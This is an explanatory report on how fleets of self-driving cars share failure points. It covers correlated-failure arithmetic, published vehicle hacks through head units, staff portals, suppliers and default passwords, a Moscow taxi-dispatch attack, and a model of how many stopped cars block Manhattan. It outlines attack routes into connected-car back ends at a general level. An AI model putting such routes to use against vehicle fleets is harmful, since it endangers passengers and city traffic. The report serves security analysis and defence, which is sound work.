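# Single points of failure and checks and balances in fleets of autonomous machines: the case of self-driving cars

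## The parts of a self-driving fleet and how they can fail together

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, brakes and accelerates, with no person at the wheel. Companies that sell rides in these cars, called robotaxis, run them as a fleet, meaning many machines that have one operator and share software and services. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the clear leader in the United States. It had more than 2,500 cars in December 2025, according to the Cyprus Mail, and roughly 4,000 by October 2026. That month, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relayed a report that the company wants 20,000 within 14 months.

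Sharing software is a large part of the appeal, because engineers can correct a mistake once and send the correction to every car. A new mistake or an intruder's commands can spread the same way. Human drivers cause a great many crashes, but they are separate people, and one bad file doesn't stop 2,500 of them in the same minute. Whether one could stop a whole fleet of self-driving cars depends first on which parts the cars share.

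### One ride, part by part

When a passenger orders a car on her phone, a login service checks her account. The operator's servers, called the back end, then pick a nearby car and send it the pickup address over the cellular network. Inside the car, a telematics unit, which is more or less a built-in mobile phone, receives the message and passes it to the driving computer.

Waymo's cars carry lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), radar and cameras. The software continuously compares their readings with a preloaded map, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Each car has its own copy of the map, but all the copies come from a single map made by the operator.

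The driving computer sends its decisions to the brakes and steering over the car's internal control network. A conventional car has about 100 small computers, called electronic control units, each in charge of one function, according to the survey *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025). These units exchange messages through a central gateway, over a type of shared wiring called the CAN (Controller Area Network) bus. Newer designs replace most of them with a few controllers, each covering one zone of the car, and one powerful central computer. This saves wiring and makes updates easier, but it also makes more functions depend on the same software. Some of the concentration that worries people about fleets is therefore also happening inside each car, and Sghaier and colleagues warn that an attacker who finds a flaw in the shared software may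 compromise several functions at once.

Halfway through the trip, the car meets a row of cones and its software can't choose a way past them. It sends a request to remote assistance, whose staff answer a driverless car's questions or give it guidance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these agents were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Waymo's agents give advice, which the driving software can reject.

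Other companies give their remote staff different powers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that it allows no remote driving (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla told the same senator that its remote staff can nudge a car forwards or backwards, lock and unlock its doors, reboot its systems and change its destination. As a last resort, they can drive it directly at up to 10 miles per hour. An intruder who took over the remote channel would start with the same powers as the remote staff, except for any commands the vehicle's onboard software refuses.

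At night the car returns to its depot and downloads new software from the update server. This is called an over-the-air update because the software reaches the car by radio, without a workshop visit. Sghaier and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which suppliers write pieces of the software and the car maker assembles them and uploads the result to its servers. To keep outsiders from loading their own software, the maker signs each release with a signing key, a secret number used to create a digital signature. Every car uses a matching public number to check the signature and rejects any file that fails the check.

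Some of these parts exist in every car and others exist once for the whole fleet. Most have a side of each kind:

| Part | What exists once per car | What exists once per fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A set of cameras, lidar and radar | The design and the calibration procedure |
| Driving computer | The hardware | The driving software, of which each car runs a copy |
| Internal control network | Wiring, gateway and control units | The design and the software on the units |
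| Cellular link | The telematics unit | The contract with a carrier, whose network may serve several fleets |
| Back end | Nothing | The servers that hold accounts, assign trips and send commands |
| Login service | Nothing, or a certificate that identifies the car | The service that recognises passengers, staff and cars |
| Maps | A copy | The master map |
| Update server | Nothing | The server and the release process |
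| Signing keys | The public number | The secret key, or a handful of them |
| Remote assistance | The software that sends requests | One pool of staff and their tools |

A back end counts as "once per fleet" even though it normally runs on many servers, perhaps in several cities. Those servers run the same program under the same administrators, so many faults, and nearly all break-ins at the administrator level, affect all of them together.

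Each car has its own driving computer, so a burnt-out chip in one car doesn't affect the others. But every car runs the same program, so a flaw in that program affects the whole fleet. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) describes similar risks in the cloud services behind the cars: a malicious update may reach an entire fleet, a corrupted map may cause routing failures over a wide area, and bad training data may weaken perception in every car that uses the resulting model. The paper analyzes what could happen but doesn't count how often it does. Faults can also extend beyond one fleet, because operators that buy the same component from a supplier share any fault in it.

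### Connected cars and self-driving cars

Much of what researchers know about hacking cars comes from vehicles driven by humans, so it helps to distinguish connected cars from self-driving cars. NVCOG, a regional council of governments in Connecticut, defines a connected car as one that communicates electronically with its driver, other cars, roadside equipment or the cloud. A self-driving car operates without direct driver input and is designed so that nobody has to keep watching the road. The online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that together can perform the "entire dynamic driving task", which covers moment-to-moment steering and speed control and the monitoring they require.

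An ordinary new family car with a phone app is connected but not self-driving, while a robotaxi is both connected and self-driving. The engineering body SAE International rates driving automation on a scale from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (the system drives everywhere). At level 2, the car may handle steering and speed while the driver monitors it. Today's driverless taxis are at level 4, which means the system needs no human as long as it stays within the conditions its makers designed it for.

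Connected human-driven cars and robotaxis both rely on telematics units, back ends and update servers, so the 2015 hack of a Jeep with a human driver is still relevant to robotaxis. A person whose dashboard goes dark can usually still brake and pull over, and different people will do this at different times and places. When a robotaxi cannot continue, its software should bring it to a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. This is nearly always the right outcome for a single car, but a whole fleet stopping at once on a weekday evening could itself cause harm.

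### Terms for shared failure and its remedies

A *single point of failure* is a part whose failure or capture is enough to disable or misdirect the whole system. For example, if the program that assigns trips crashes and has no backup, no car in any city gets a new passenger, even if every car works.

A *common-cause failure* is several parts failing together because of one shared cause. Engineers knew the problem from factories and power plants long before robotaxis. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists vibration, temperature, miscalibration and poor maintenance among the typical causes, and notes that the parts that fail are usually identical. In a fleet, the identical part is most often the software. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several incidents in which a handful of them drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly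 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

*Redundancy* means having more than one part that can do the same job. Waymo's reply to Senator Markey describes duplicate computing and sensing in each car, and four remote-assistance centres: one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in the Philippines. If one centre has an outage, the system reassigns its work to another. This protects well against a fire in one building, but less well against a surge of requests to all four centres at once, which is roughly what followed the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

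In any system, a second part is no backup against a weakness it shares with the first. The University of Idaho's text describes common-cause failure as turning redundant parts back into a single point of failure. When one event knocks out several components, nuclear engineers count a single failure. The usual remedy is *diversity*, which means using redundant parts that differ in design, so that one flaw doesn't affect them all. A camera and a radar unit are a more diverse pair than two cameras, because the glare that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar.

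A *barrier* is a measure that stops a fault or an intruder from passing from one part to another. The on-board check of remote advice is meant to be a barrier: if an agent suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, whether by mistake or because someone has stolen the agent's account, the driving software should reject it. Every company that answered Senator Markey claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. But his office says that an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, into an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim. So it seems safer to treat this barrier as a design goal, since outsiders have yet to confirm that it works.

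*Checks and balances* are arrangements in which no party or machine can direct the fleet alone, and others can refuse or correct its instructions. For example, an update might reach the cars only after both the operator's engineers and a separate safety organisation had approved it. Eslami and Yu propose a version within a single car. One AI component interprets what the passenger wants, and another proposes manoeuvres. A simple rule-based program with no AI in it then checks each proposal against fixed limits before it reaches the controls, so no component approves its own proposals. Barriers limit how far a problem spreads but don't determine who may give orders, so a fleet with excellent barriers between its cars can still let one administrator command them all.

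### A worked example with 2,500 cars

How much difference does sharing make? Take a fleet of 2,500 cars, about Waymo's size at the end of 2025, and suppose that on any given day each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping in the road and staying there. (The chance is made up to keep the arithmetic easy. It isn't a measurement of any real fleet.)

Some failures are independent, such as a flat battery in one car and a dead sensor in another. These stop an average of 0.25 cars per day (2,500 divided by 10,000). On about 78 days in 100 no car stops, and on most of the others only one does. Five or more would stop on the same day about once in 400 years. A day with 100 or more would effectively never happen, since its probability is a decimal point followed by over 200 zeros.

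If each car's risk stays at 1 in 10,000 per day but the cause is fully shared, all the cars stop whenever one does. A single car's passengers would notice no difference, because the risk for that car is unchanged. The fleet still averages 0.25 stopped cars per day, but now all 2,500 cars stop together on one day in 10,000, or once every 27 years or so on average, and none stop on the other days.

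Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes, and a formula covers the range. Write N for the number of cars, p for the chance that a given car stops on a given day, and r for the correlation between any two cars, where 0 means that one car's stopping tells you nothing about the other and 1 means that they always stop together. The variance of the daily number of stopped cars, a measure of how widely that number swings around its average, is

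Variance = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

The formula adds two kinds of term. Each of the N cars contributes its own variance, p(1 − p). Each pair of cars also contributes a covariance, r p(1 − p), because the total varies more when cars tend to stop together. The covariance enters N(N − 1) times, since every pair counts in both orders. Taking out the common factor leaves the bracket.

With r = 0, the bracket equals 1 and the variance is 0.25, so the typical swing (the standard deviation, or square root of the variance) is half a car. With r = 1, the bracket equals 2,500 and the variance is about 625, so the typical swing is 25 cars. Correlation does not change the expected number of stopped cars, but it concentrates the stops on fewer, far worse days.

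Even a small correlation greatly increases the variance, because a fleet of 2,500 cars has about 3.1 million pairs. At r = 0.01, which would be hard to notice by watching any two cars, the variance is already 26 times what it would be if the cars were independent. If nine-tenths of each car's risk is specific to that car and one-tenth comes from a cause that stops every car, r is about 0.1 and the whole fleet stops about once in 270 years. The variance alone wouldn't reveal this pattern, because more frequent stoppages that each hit only one city's cars could produce a similar r. An operator therefore needs to know what the shared cause is as well as how strong it is.

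Shared failures get worse as the fleet grows. At 20,000 cars and the same p, the independent fleet has two stopped cars on an average day, which a towing crew can handle. The fully shared fleet still stops only about once in 27 years, but each time it leaves all 20,000 cars standing in the road.

Experience teaches very little about the shared case. Over five years, the independent fleet would record around 450 stopped cars. The fully shared fleet would have about an 83% chance of recording none, and its managers would have good reason to think it was safer. The nuclear industry has the same difficulty. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026) observe in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* that common-cause failures are rare but can significantly affect whether a plant's safety systems are available. The industry has an international project for exchanging data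 on these failures.

There is some evidence on which model better fits robotaxis. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan (Spooky, 2026, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*). The police blamed a system failure (Info.sk, 2026, *Autonómne vozidlá zlyhali*). No plausible value of p would produce this result if the cars failed independently.

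### Accident and attack

The failures described so far are accidents, which nobody intends, such as a bug, a worn part, a power cut, or a tired employee loading the wrong file. An attack is a failure that somebody causes on purpose. A bystander may not be able to tell the two apart, and they often involve the same parts. But the arithmetic above applies only to failures that happen by chance, so it understates the risk from attacks.

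Random faults can occur in any part in the table, but most occur in parts that exist once per car, because there are thousands of those. Attackers can choose to target the parts in the right-hand column. In the formula, an accident occurs at whatever r the fleet already has, while attackers look for the component that brings r as close to 1 as possible.

They also pick the moment. Random stops fall at four in the morning as readily as at six in the evening, whereas someone with access to a back end can wait for the evening rush. (Accidents aren't always randomly timed either. An earthquake could put out the traffic lights, damage the phone network and flood the remote staff with requests, all within the hour in which a city most needs its roads. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, raised the earthquake case in the Cyprus Mail's report on the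 San Francisco power cut.)

Identical backups lose the most value when the threat is an attacker rather than random failure. If a car has two computers, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, the chance that both fail that day is 1 in a million. But the second computer adds almost no protection against an attacker who has found a flaw in that model, because the same attack works on both. Unlike a bug, an attacker can also respond to the repair, for example by locking engineers out of the login service they are trying to fix.

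None of this gives the probability of an attack, and a figure like 1 in 10,000 per day can't be used in its place. An operator can't calculate the probability from past years either, because it depends on what an attacker stands to gain, and a fleet of 20,000 cars is a more attractive target than a fleet of 2,500. Attacks take skill and money and carry a risk of prison, and many fleets may never face a serious one.

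## How one break-in can reach many cars

To break into many cars at once, an attacker needs a weakness that the cars share and a channel that reaches all of them. Most of the public evidence on both comes from security researchers, who usually give the maker time to fix a weakness before publishing it. Nearly all the cars they have studied had human drivers, though robotaxis rely on the same kinds of shared parts.

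### The Jeep Cherokee demonstration

In July 2015 two researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, attacked a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it. They did this from miles away, without having touched the car. They shut down the engine on a highway and later disabled the brakes, according to *Kill Switch*, a 2019 report by the American campaign group Consumer Watchdog. *Connected and Exposed* (Hegyi and Erdődi, 2025) also lists steering among the systems they controlled, although that worked only when the Jeep was in reverse.

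The failure was in the head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen that runs the radio and navigation. It had a cellular connection and a path to the CAN bus, which carries commands to the engine and brakes. The designers of the bus gave no thought to security in the 1980s, when an attacker would have needed to be in the car.

Other models had the same head unit, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Owners had to load the new software from a USB stick or visit a dealer, so the repair reached the cars one by one. Sprint, the cellular carrier whose network had exposed all the cars, could act much faster by blocking the traffic that the attack needed. Its network was the only place where someone could protect all the cars at once.

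Sergey Anufrienko, a researcher at the security company Kaspersky, says large carmakers have since removed many of the easy flaws (interview in Kaspersky ICS CERT, *Security researchers are the main factor motivating automakers to invest*, 2025). His colleague Alexander Kozlov counts the head unit among the least vulnerable parts of a car, because it checks the signature on its software and usually sits behind a gateway. But he expects cars with the old weaknesses to stay on the road for at least another 15 or 20 years.

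### The back end and its staff accounts

In November 2024 the security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah broke into STARLINK, the service that connects Subaru's cars to its servers. In *Hacking Subaru*, published in January 2025, Curry says he started with the customer app and found it well protected. The two researchers got in through the web portal for Subaru's employees, where the password-reset function didn't verify the identity of the person using it. A second login check also failed to stop them.

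One employee's account was enough to reach every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. The researchers could start and stop engines, lock and unlock doors, and see where a car was and where it had been over the past year, to within five metres. With a friend's permission, they unlocked her car knowing only its number plate, and she received no notification. Subaru repaired the portal about 16 hours after the first report, and Curry says nobody had exploited the flaw maliciously.

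The cars worked correctly and carried out valid commands from their usual server, so a better lock or gateway in the car would have made no difference. The researchers did not have to gain any special privileges once they were logged in. Curry points out that an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a driver in California as routine work, without setting off an alarm.

Car dealers have such accounts too. At Kia, an attacker who had a dealer account and knew a car's number plate could register as its owner and command it through the normal app, SC Media reported. OODA Loop's *Flaws in Major Automaker's Dealership Systems Allowed Car Hacking, Personal Data Theft* describes a portal used by more than 1,000 dealerships of another, unnamed maker. A researcher gained administrator access to it and could unlock, track and start cars knowing only a customer's name. Both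 makers fixed the flaws after the reports. Curry's *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry*, an earlier survey from the same circle of researchers, has comparable findings for Porsche and several other makers, so the problem wasn't unique to Subaru.

### A contractor's systems

Most of the back-end cases went no further than locks and engine start. Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) describes an audit of one unnamed carmaker that went much further. Starting at a contractor, the researchers used a flaw in its public wiki, weak staff passwords, files with login details for the maker's servers, and a misconfigured firewall on the maker's side to gain full control of the telematics system for all of the maker's connected cars.

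From there the researchers could load modified software onto a car's telematics unit, something update signing is supposed to prevent. They used the unit to reach the CAN bus, and through it the engine and transmission. Kaspersky says an attacker could have forced a gear shift or switched off the engine while the car was moving.

This is the closest anyone has publicly come to combining the deep access of the Jeep hack with the broad reach of the Subaru one, but the account should be read with some caution. Kaspersky sells security products to the car industry, and it doesn't name the maker, say how many cars were affected or give a date for the repair. Reaching a test car's gearbox also doesn't prove that an attacker could shift gears in every car at once. Still, the account specifies which parts failed, and none of them is unusual.

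Even if the maker had run its own servers well, it would still have depended on a contractor's password policy. A robotaxi operator depends in the same way on every outside firm that has a login to its back end.

### One supplier, several makers

SiriusXM, the satellite radio company, also runs a service that passes remote commands to the cars of several competing makers. *Hackers Could Remotely Unlock and Start Connected Cars Through SiriusXM Vulnerability* (Stumpf, 2022) reported that the service needed only a car's identification number to accept a command. Anyone can read that number through the windscreen. Curry confirmed that he could unlock and start Honda, Acura, Nissan and Infiniti cars this way. SiriusXM also listed BMW, Hyundai and Toyota as customers, but he didn't confirm the flaw for those makes. The company had fixed it by the time the news came out.

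Spireon, which provides tracking for more than 15 million vehicles, had a flaw that let Curry's team locate cars, unlock them and start their engines, according to ITPro's *Research*. Some emergency services used its devices.

On 7 November 2026 Shah and Curry published a case in which the shared product wasn't defective. Two carmakers, unnamed at their own request, ran their customer logins on the same ForgeRock identity software. Both had left the factory-set password on its administration console, although ForgeRock had told customers to remove or protect the console, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*.

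The researchers could enter any customer's account on those servers, which let them locate that customer's car, lock or unlock it, and start or stop its engine, as the owner can through the app. They tried this on a test car with its owner standing beside it. According to Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with “admin” password*, the owner's app stayed logged in during the takeover, so an ordinary customer would have had little reason to suspect anything.

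Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports that the affected cars were in the United States for one maker and in the United States, Canada and Australia for the other. Nobody has published the number of cars affected. Both makers fixed the flaw about two hours after the report. It is unclear whether anyone had already misused it, since neither write-up says if the researchers checked, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

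Another weakness of the Australian system was that its administrator credentials were in a file inside the Android app that every customer downloads, Shah told iTnews (*Admin creds left in carmaker app opened doors to vehicles*). Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers also used an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to search for an unprotected entrance to the server, and that it found one.

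iTnews writes of one carmaker behind two brands, where the other outlets count two carmakers. It matters a little which is right. If there were two independent companies, each of them skipped the same basic instruction, and other customers of the same software may well have skipped it too. If there was only one, a single careless team would explain everything.

### A device in two million cars

KARR is an anti-theft device that car dealers, mostly in Southern California, have installed under dashboards since 2017. It lets a phone lock and unlock the car over Bluetooth, sound the horn, flash the lights and prevent a parked car from starting. If the buyer doesn't want to pay for it, the dealer leaves it in place and switched on, so many owners don't know it is there.

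These dealer-installed anti-theft devices all rely on the same secret key, so anyone who extracts it from one can use it on all of them. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* puts the number of vulnerable cars at 2.2 million or more. The device can't start the engine or stop one that is running, but a thief who uses the key to get in can then start the car with locksmiths' tools.

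The manufacturer told Popular Science that the flaw affects a small percentage of its devices, that the attack is highly complex, and that it knows of no real theft by this method. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the researchers' estimate of 2.2 million affected cars. If those cars had 5% of all KARR devices, the total would be 44 million, far more than California's dealers could have installed.

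KARR is an almost pure example of a weakness that many cars share, but with no common channel through which to attack them all at once. The attacker has to come within about five yards of each car, so a gang could rob a great many cars over a year but couldn't immobilise a city at rush hour.

In 2015 researchers at the same university studied a different plug-in device, a dongle that insurers and fleet operators used to record how people drove. Hegyi and Erdődi recount that the researchers operated the wipers and brakes of a Corvette by sending the dongle text messages. Text messages provide the missing channel because they can be sent from anywhere to any number of recipients.

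*Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers told KARR's manufacturer about the flaw on 21 January 2025 and that the repair came out on 20 July 2026. That took 18 months, compared with two hours for the login servers and 16 hours for Subaru's portal. The repair doesn't protect a car until its owner installs it through an app, and some owners don't know they have the device.

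The break-ins that reached the most cars at once did so because the faulty part was in one place, which also made it the quickest to fix. This is an advantage of centralised fleets, but it helps only if the first person to find the flaw reports it. A malicious intruder at Subaru would have had access to all the connected cars until someone noticed.

### How much control an intruder gains

"Hacked" can mean anything from reading a car's mileage to cutting its brakes. It helps to sort the demonstrated cases by the most that the intruder could do:

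| Access | What the intruder can do | Demonstrated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Information | See locations and personal details | A leak at Volkswagen's software company, covering about 800,000 electric cars |
| App commands | Unlock the doors; start a parked car's engine | Subaru, Kia, SiriusXM, Spireon and the login servers of 2026 |
| Immobilising | Keep a parked car from starting | KARR |
| Driving functions | Cut the engine, shift gears, brake or steer while the car moves | Jeep, the Corvette dongle, a Tesla Model S and the maker that Kaspersky audited |

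Hegyi and Erdődi describe the Volkswagen and Tesla cases. Volkswagen's leak came to light in late 2024. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent went through a Tesla's browser and gateway and could apply the brakes while the car was moving.

Most of the break-ins through a back end are in the second row. They harm privacy and help thieves, but they don't cause crashes. "Engine stop" was less alarming than it sounds, because Shah and Curry's 2026 tests involved a stationary car and they don't report stopping one in traffic. Three of the four cases in the bottom row were demonstrations on individual cars. Kaspersky's audit is the exception, because its route ran through the whole fleet's telematics system.

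In a 2024 talk, the security firm IOActive reported flaws that gave an attacker full control of an entire fleet of cars, heavy trucks and cranes, according to Auto-ISAC's *Scalable Attacks on Connected Vehicles* (2024). The speakers had tested only a few devices and warned against drawing conclusions about the industry from them.

Robotaxis don't fit this ladder neatly because their back end routinely sends them to new destinations, whereas in a family car a human chooses the destination and the back end at most suggests a route. Someone with no more than Subaru-style access to a robotaxi operator's servers might be able to send every car to the same street without direct control of the brakes or steering. Anufrienko calls self-driving cars the most attractive targets for attacks on driving functions, and asks what would happen if somebody sent all of them to an airport. Kaspersky ICS CERT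 doesn't demonstrate such an attack, and none of the cases above involved a robotaxi fleet.

Attackers can also misdirect a car without breaking in. Hegyi and Erdődi report that in 2020 researchers put small stickers on a speed-limit sign, and a Tesla accelerated towards 85 mph in a 35 mph zone. Every car with the same perception software might misread that sign, but only if it drives past.

### Where researchers find the flaws

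The sequence of break-ins from the Jeep to the login servers suggests that the weak points have moved out of the car, and there is some systematic evidence for this. Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology analysed 413 software vulnerabilities that the car industry reported between 2022 and 2024. The share in mobile apps, websites and cloud services had almost tripled in a decade, according to the Polish technology magazine CHIP. More of these flaws are now rated serious or critical, and attackers could still get in through default passwords that had never been changed. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (Basu and Staron, 2025) found the same shift from embedded software to external applications in data from 2018 to 2024.

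The car itself is still vulnerable. *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software* (Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2025) attributes nearly 67% of the flaws reported over eight years to the chip systems inside cars. The results are compatible, since a share can triple and still be the smaller one. Competing carmakers buy the same chips, so a flaw at one chip company can also give attackers access to hundreds of thousands of cars of different brands, as CHIP notes.

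Counts like these also depend on where researchers choose to look. Anufrienko estimates that about half of all published reports on car vulnerabilities concern the head unit, and he attributes this to its resemblance to the computers that researchers already know. Counts also ignore how many cars each flaw affects, which matters more to a fleet operator than the number of flaws. A flaw in one model's radio counts the same as a flaw in a staff portal that opens every car a company has sold in three countries.

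### What attackers have actually done

In 2010 a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, disabled more than 100 of its customers' cars. The dealership had fitted them with devices that could block the ignition and sound the horn when a buyer fell behind on payments. The former employee had lost his own access along with his job, so he used a colleague's password. Customers found that their cars wouldn't start, and some had to disconnect the battery to silence the horn. The device couldn't stop a running engine, so nobody lost power on the road. The dealership ended the attack by resetting its passwords.

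This is still one of the clearest malicious attacks on many cars at once, and it took no technical skill. Every part worked as its designers intended. The attack succeeded because the system treated anyone who typed the password as entitled to it, and let one employee's account disable all the cars.

GPS trackers exposed vehicles to a similar attack on a larger scale. In 2019 a hacker who called himself L&M told the news site Motherboard that he had entered thousands of accounts on two tracking services, ProTrack and iTrack, many of which still had their default password. He said he could have switched off the engines of some vehicles that were stopped or moving slowly, but had never done so.

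On 1 September 2022 somebody placed false orders with Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service, and sent dozens of drivers to the same address on Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main road in Moscow. The hacker collective Anonymous claimed responsibility. Yandex said the drivers spent about 40 minutes in the resulting jam. The attackers manipulated the dispatch system without taking over any cars, and the drivers went where the app sent them. A human driver who arrives can see that something is wrong, cancel the order and turn round, but a robotaxi would keep following its instructions unless an engineer had set a limit on how many cars may go to one address.

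More recently, criminals have mostly attacked car companies. An attack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 affected about 5,000 organisations in Britain and drove several suppliers into bankruptcy, and intruders stole personal data from Stellantis through an outside service provider, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026). These attacks did a lot of economic damage but didn't change how any car drove. Car thieves also break into vehicles electronically, for example by intercepting a digital key's signal or connecting to the wiring behind a headlight, but they have to be near the car and they steal one at a time.

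There is no public record of a criminal or state attack that took over steering, braking or acceleration across a fleet. In October 2025 Anufrienko said that he and his colleagues knew of no real attack that had remotely disabled the brakes or set off the airbags of even a single targeted car. This is one specialist team's judgement, and an intelligence service capable of such an attack would have strong reason to keep the ability secret until it wanted to use it.

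A working attack on a car's modem can cost about a million dollars on the black market, Kozlov says, and the attacker then needs a way into the control units, which vary considerably between vehicles. Attacking a private car this way is unprofitable. Kaspersky ICS CERT's researchers think attacks on taxi fleets and mining trucks could be profitable, because an operator losing money every hour its vehicles are idle might pay a ransom. A robotaxi fleet is also more uniform than the traffic around it, so an attacker who had paid to get into one car would have paid for most of the work needed to get into the others.

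### The warning of 3,000 deaths

In 2019, Consumer Watchdog warned of a far worse attack. Drawing on a group of anonymous car-industry engineers, it said that a fleet-wide hack of ordinary connected cars at rush hour could kill about 3,000 people in American cities, about as many as died on 11 September 2001. It said a damaging attack on American vehicles was inevitable without better security, and called for a switch in every car that would physically cut the internet connection.

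Seven years later, no such attack has happened, and no one is known to have died from a remote hack of a fleet. This doesn't show that the danger was imaginary. If such an attack had a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of seven years without one would still be about 70%. But "inevitable" was too strong a word for an attack that nobody could put a date on.

The group's technical argument has held up in part. It said that identical software would let one flaw expose millions of vehicles, and that every demonstration until then had involved a single car. The KARR case has since confirmed the numbers, the Subaru case has confirmed that one login can reach cars across whole countries, and Kaspersky's audit found a path from the internet to the engine and gears of one maker's connected cars. The group was less accurate about how attackers get in. It described the head unit as the bridge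 in nearly every documented hack, but many of the later cases ran through servers and staff accounts. Isolating the head unit from the brakes, one of the group's main demands, would not have protected Subaru's customers.

The death toll would require control over the movement of a very large number of cars at once, which nobody has demonstrated. If one hijacked car in 100 killed somebody, an attacker would need deep control of 300,000 cars in motion before anyone cut the connection. The one-in-100 rate is a guess, and many drivers would manage to stop with a dead engine. Enough connected cars exist for such an attack, since 300,000 is only 0.6% of the 50 million that Consumer Watchdog counted on American roads in 2019. But it is about 75 times Waymo's whole fleet in October 2026. At their present size, robotaxi fleets could more plausibly be used to block a city than to kill thousands of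 people in it, and an attacker who only wants to block streets doesn't need control of the brakes or the steering.

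## How many stopped cars it takes to block a city

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many cars would have to stop at once to block Manhattan's streets. The study, by physicists at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the Massachusetts company Multiscale Systems, assumes that hackers disable a large number of connected cars at the same moment. It makes no claim about how likely such an attack is. The traffic model works the same way whatever stops the cars, so the results also apply to a bad update or a failed server.

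### Slow roads and closed roads

The team first simulated a single road with several lanes. According to Thomas, in *When Cyberattacks Bring Traffic to a Halt*, each simulated driver speeds up, brakes and changes lanes in response to nearby cars, following rules that traffic researchers already used. Some of the cars then stop and remain in place as obstacles. The team repeated the simulation with different amounts of traffic and different shares of stopped cars.

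If at least one lane stays open, drivers behind the stopped cars have to merge and a queue builds up, but traffic still gets through. If stopped cars happen to stand close together in every lane, nothing gets through.

During Wuhan's robotaxi stoppage in March 2026, some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). The car blocked only one lane, so the road stayed open, but a stopped car beside it in each of the other lanes would have closed the road.

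Physicists call the second case percolation, which means that scattered pieces link into an unbroken chain from one side to the other. Vivek and colleagues found that percolation was the key to predicting whether traffic on a road would be at a standstill just after the attack. This makes the problem much simpler, because the chance of a chain depends on where the disabled cars are and hardly at all on how the other drivers behave.

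### The blockage formula

The formula for a two-lane road is short enough to derive here. The road is L kilometres long and has ρ (rho) disabled cars per kilometre in each lane, so each lane contains ρL of them. Two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes leave no gap for a moving car to steer through if they are at most s kilometres apart along the road.

Now pick one disabled car in the left lane and one in the right. They close the road if the second car is anywhere from s behind the first to s ahead of it. This stretch has length 2s, so for cars that stopped at random places the chance is about 2s/L, and the chance that the pair leaves the road open is 1 − 2s/L. With ρL cars in each lane there are (ρL)² such pairs, and the road stays open only if every pair leaves it open. The chance P that the road is closed is therefore

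P = 1 − (1 − 2s/L)^M, where M = (ρL)²

This treats the pairs as independent, which isn't quite right because each car belongs to several pairs, but the approximation is good enough here.

On a road 1 km long with s = 14 metres, 2s/L is 0.028. With 6 disabled cars in each lane there are 36 pairs. The chance that none of them closes the road is 0.972 to the power 36, or about 36%, so the chance of blockage is about 64%. With 13 disabled cars in each lane there are 169 pairs, and the chance of blockage is 99%.

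If an attacker can reach only a quarter of those 13 cars, that leaves an average of 3.25 per lane and fewer than 11 pairs, and the chance falls to 26%. With a twentieth of the cars, the chance is about 1%. It drops so steeply because the exponent grows with the square of the density, so a twentieth of the cars make only a four-hundredth of the pairs.

The result depends strongly on the number of lanes. A single stopped car is enough to block a one-lane street. Blocking a three-lane road takes three stopped cars side by side, and the same reasoning gives an exponent that grows with the cube of the density.

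### Manhattan

The team then applied the formula to Manhattan's street network. The grid gives drivers many ways around a few closed streets, but at about 13 disabled cars per kilometre per lane, the network breaks into fragments, and cars in one can't reach another. In Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), Yanni describes the result as small islands where a driver might inch around a few blocks but couldn't cross town.

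It may seem odd that Manhattan holds together until a kilometre of two-lane road is almost certain to be closed somewhere. The reason is that a city block is much shorter than a kilometre. By the formula, 100 metres of two-lane street has only about a 43% chance of blockage at 13 cars per kilometre per lane. Mathematicians have shown that an endless square grid falls apart when random closures remove about half of its links, so a threshold in this region is plausible. (It is only a rough check, since Manhattan's streets vary in length and width.)

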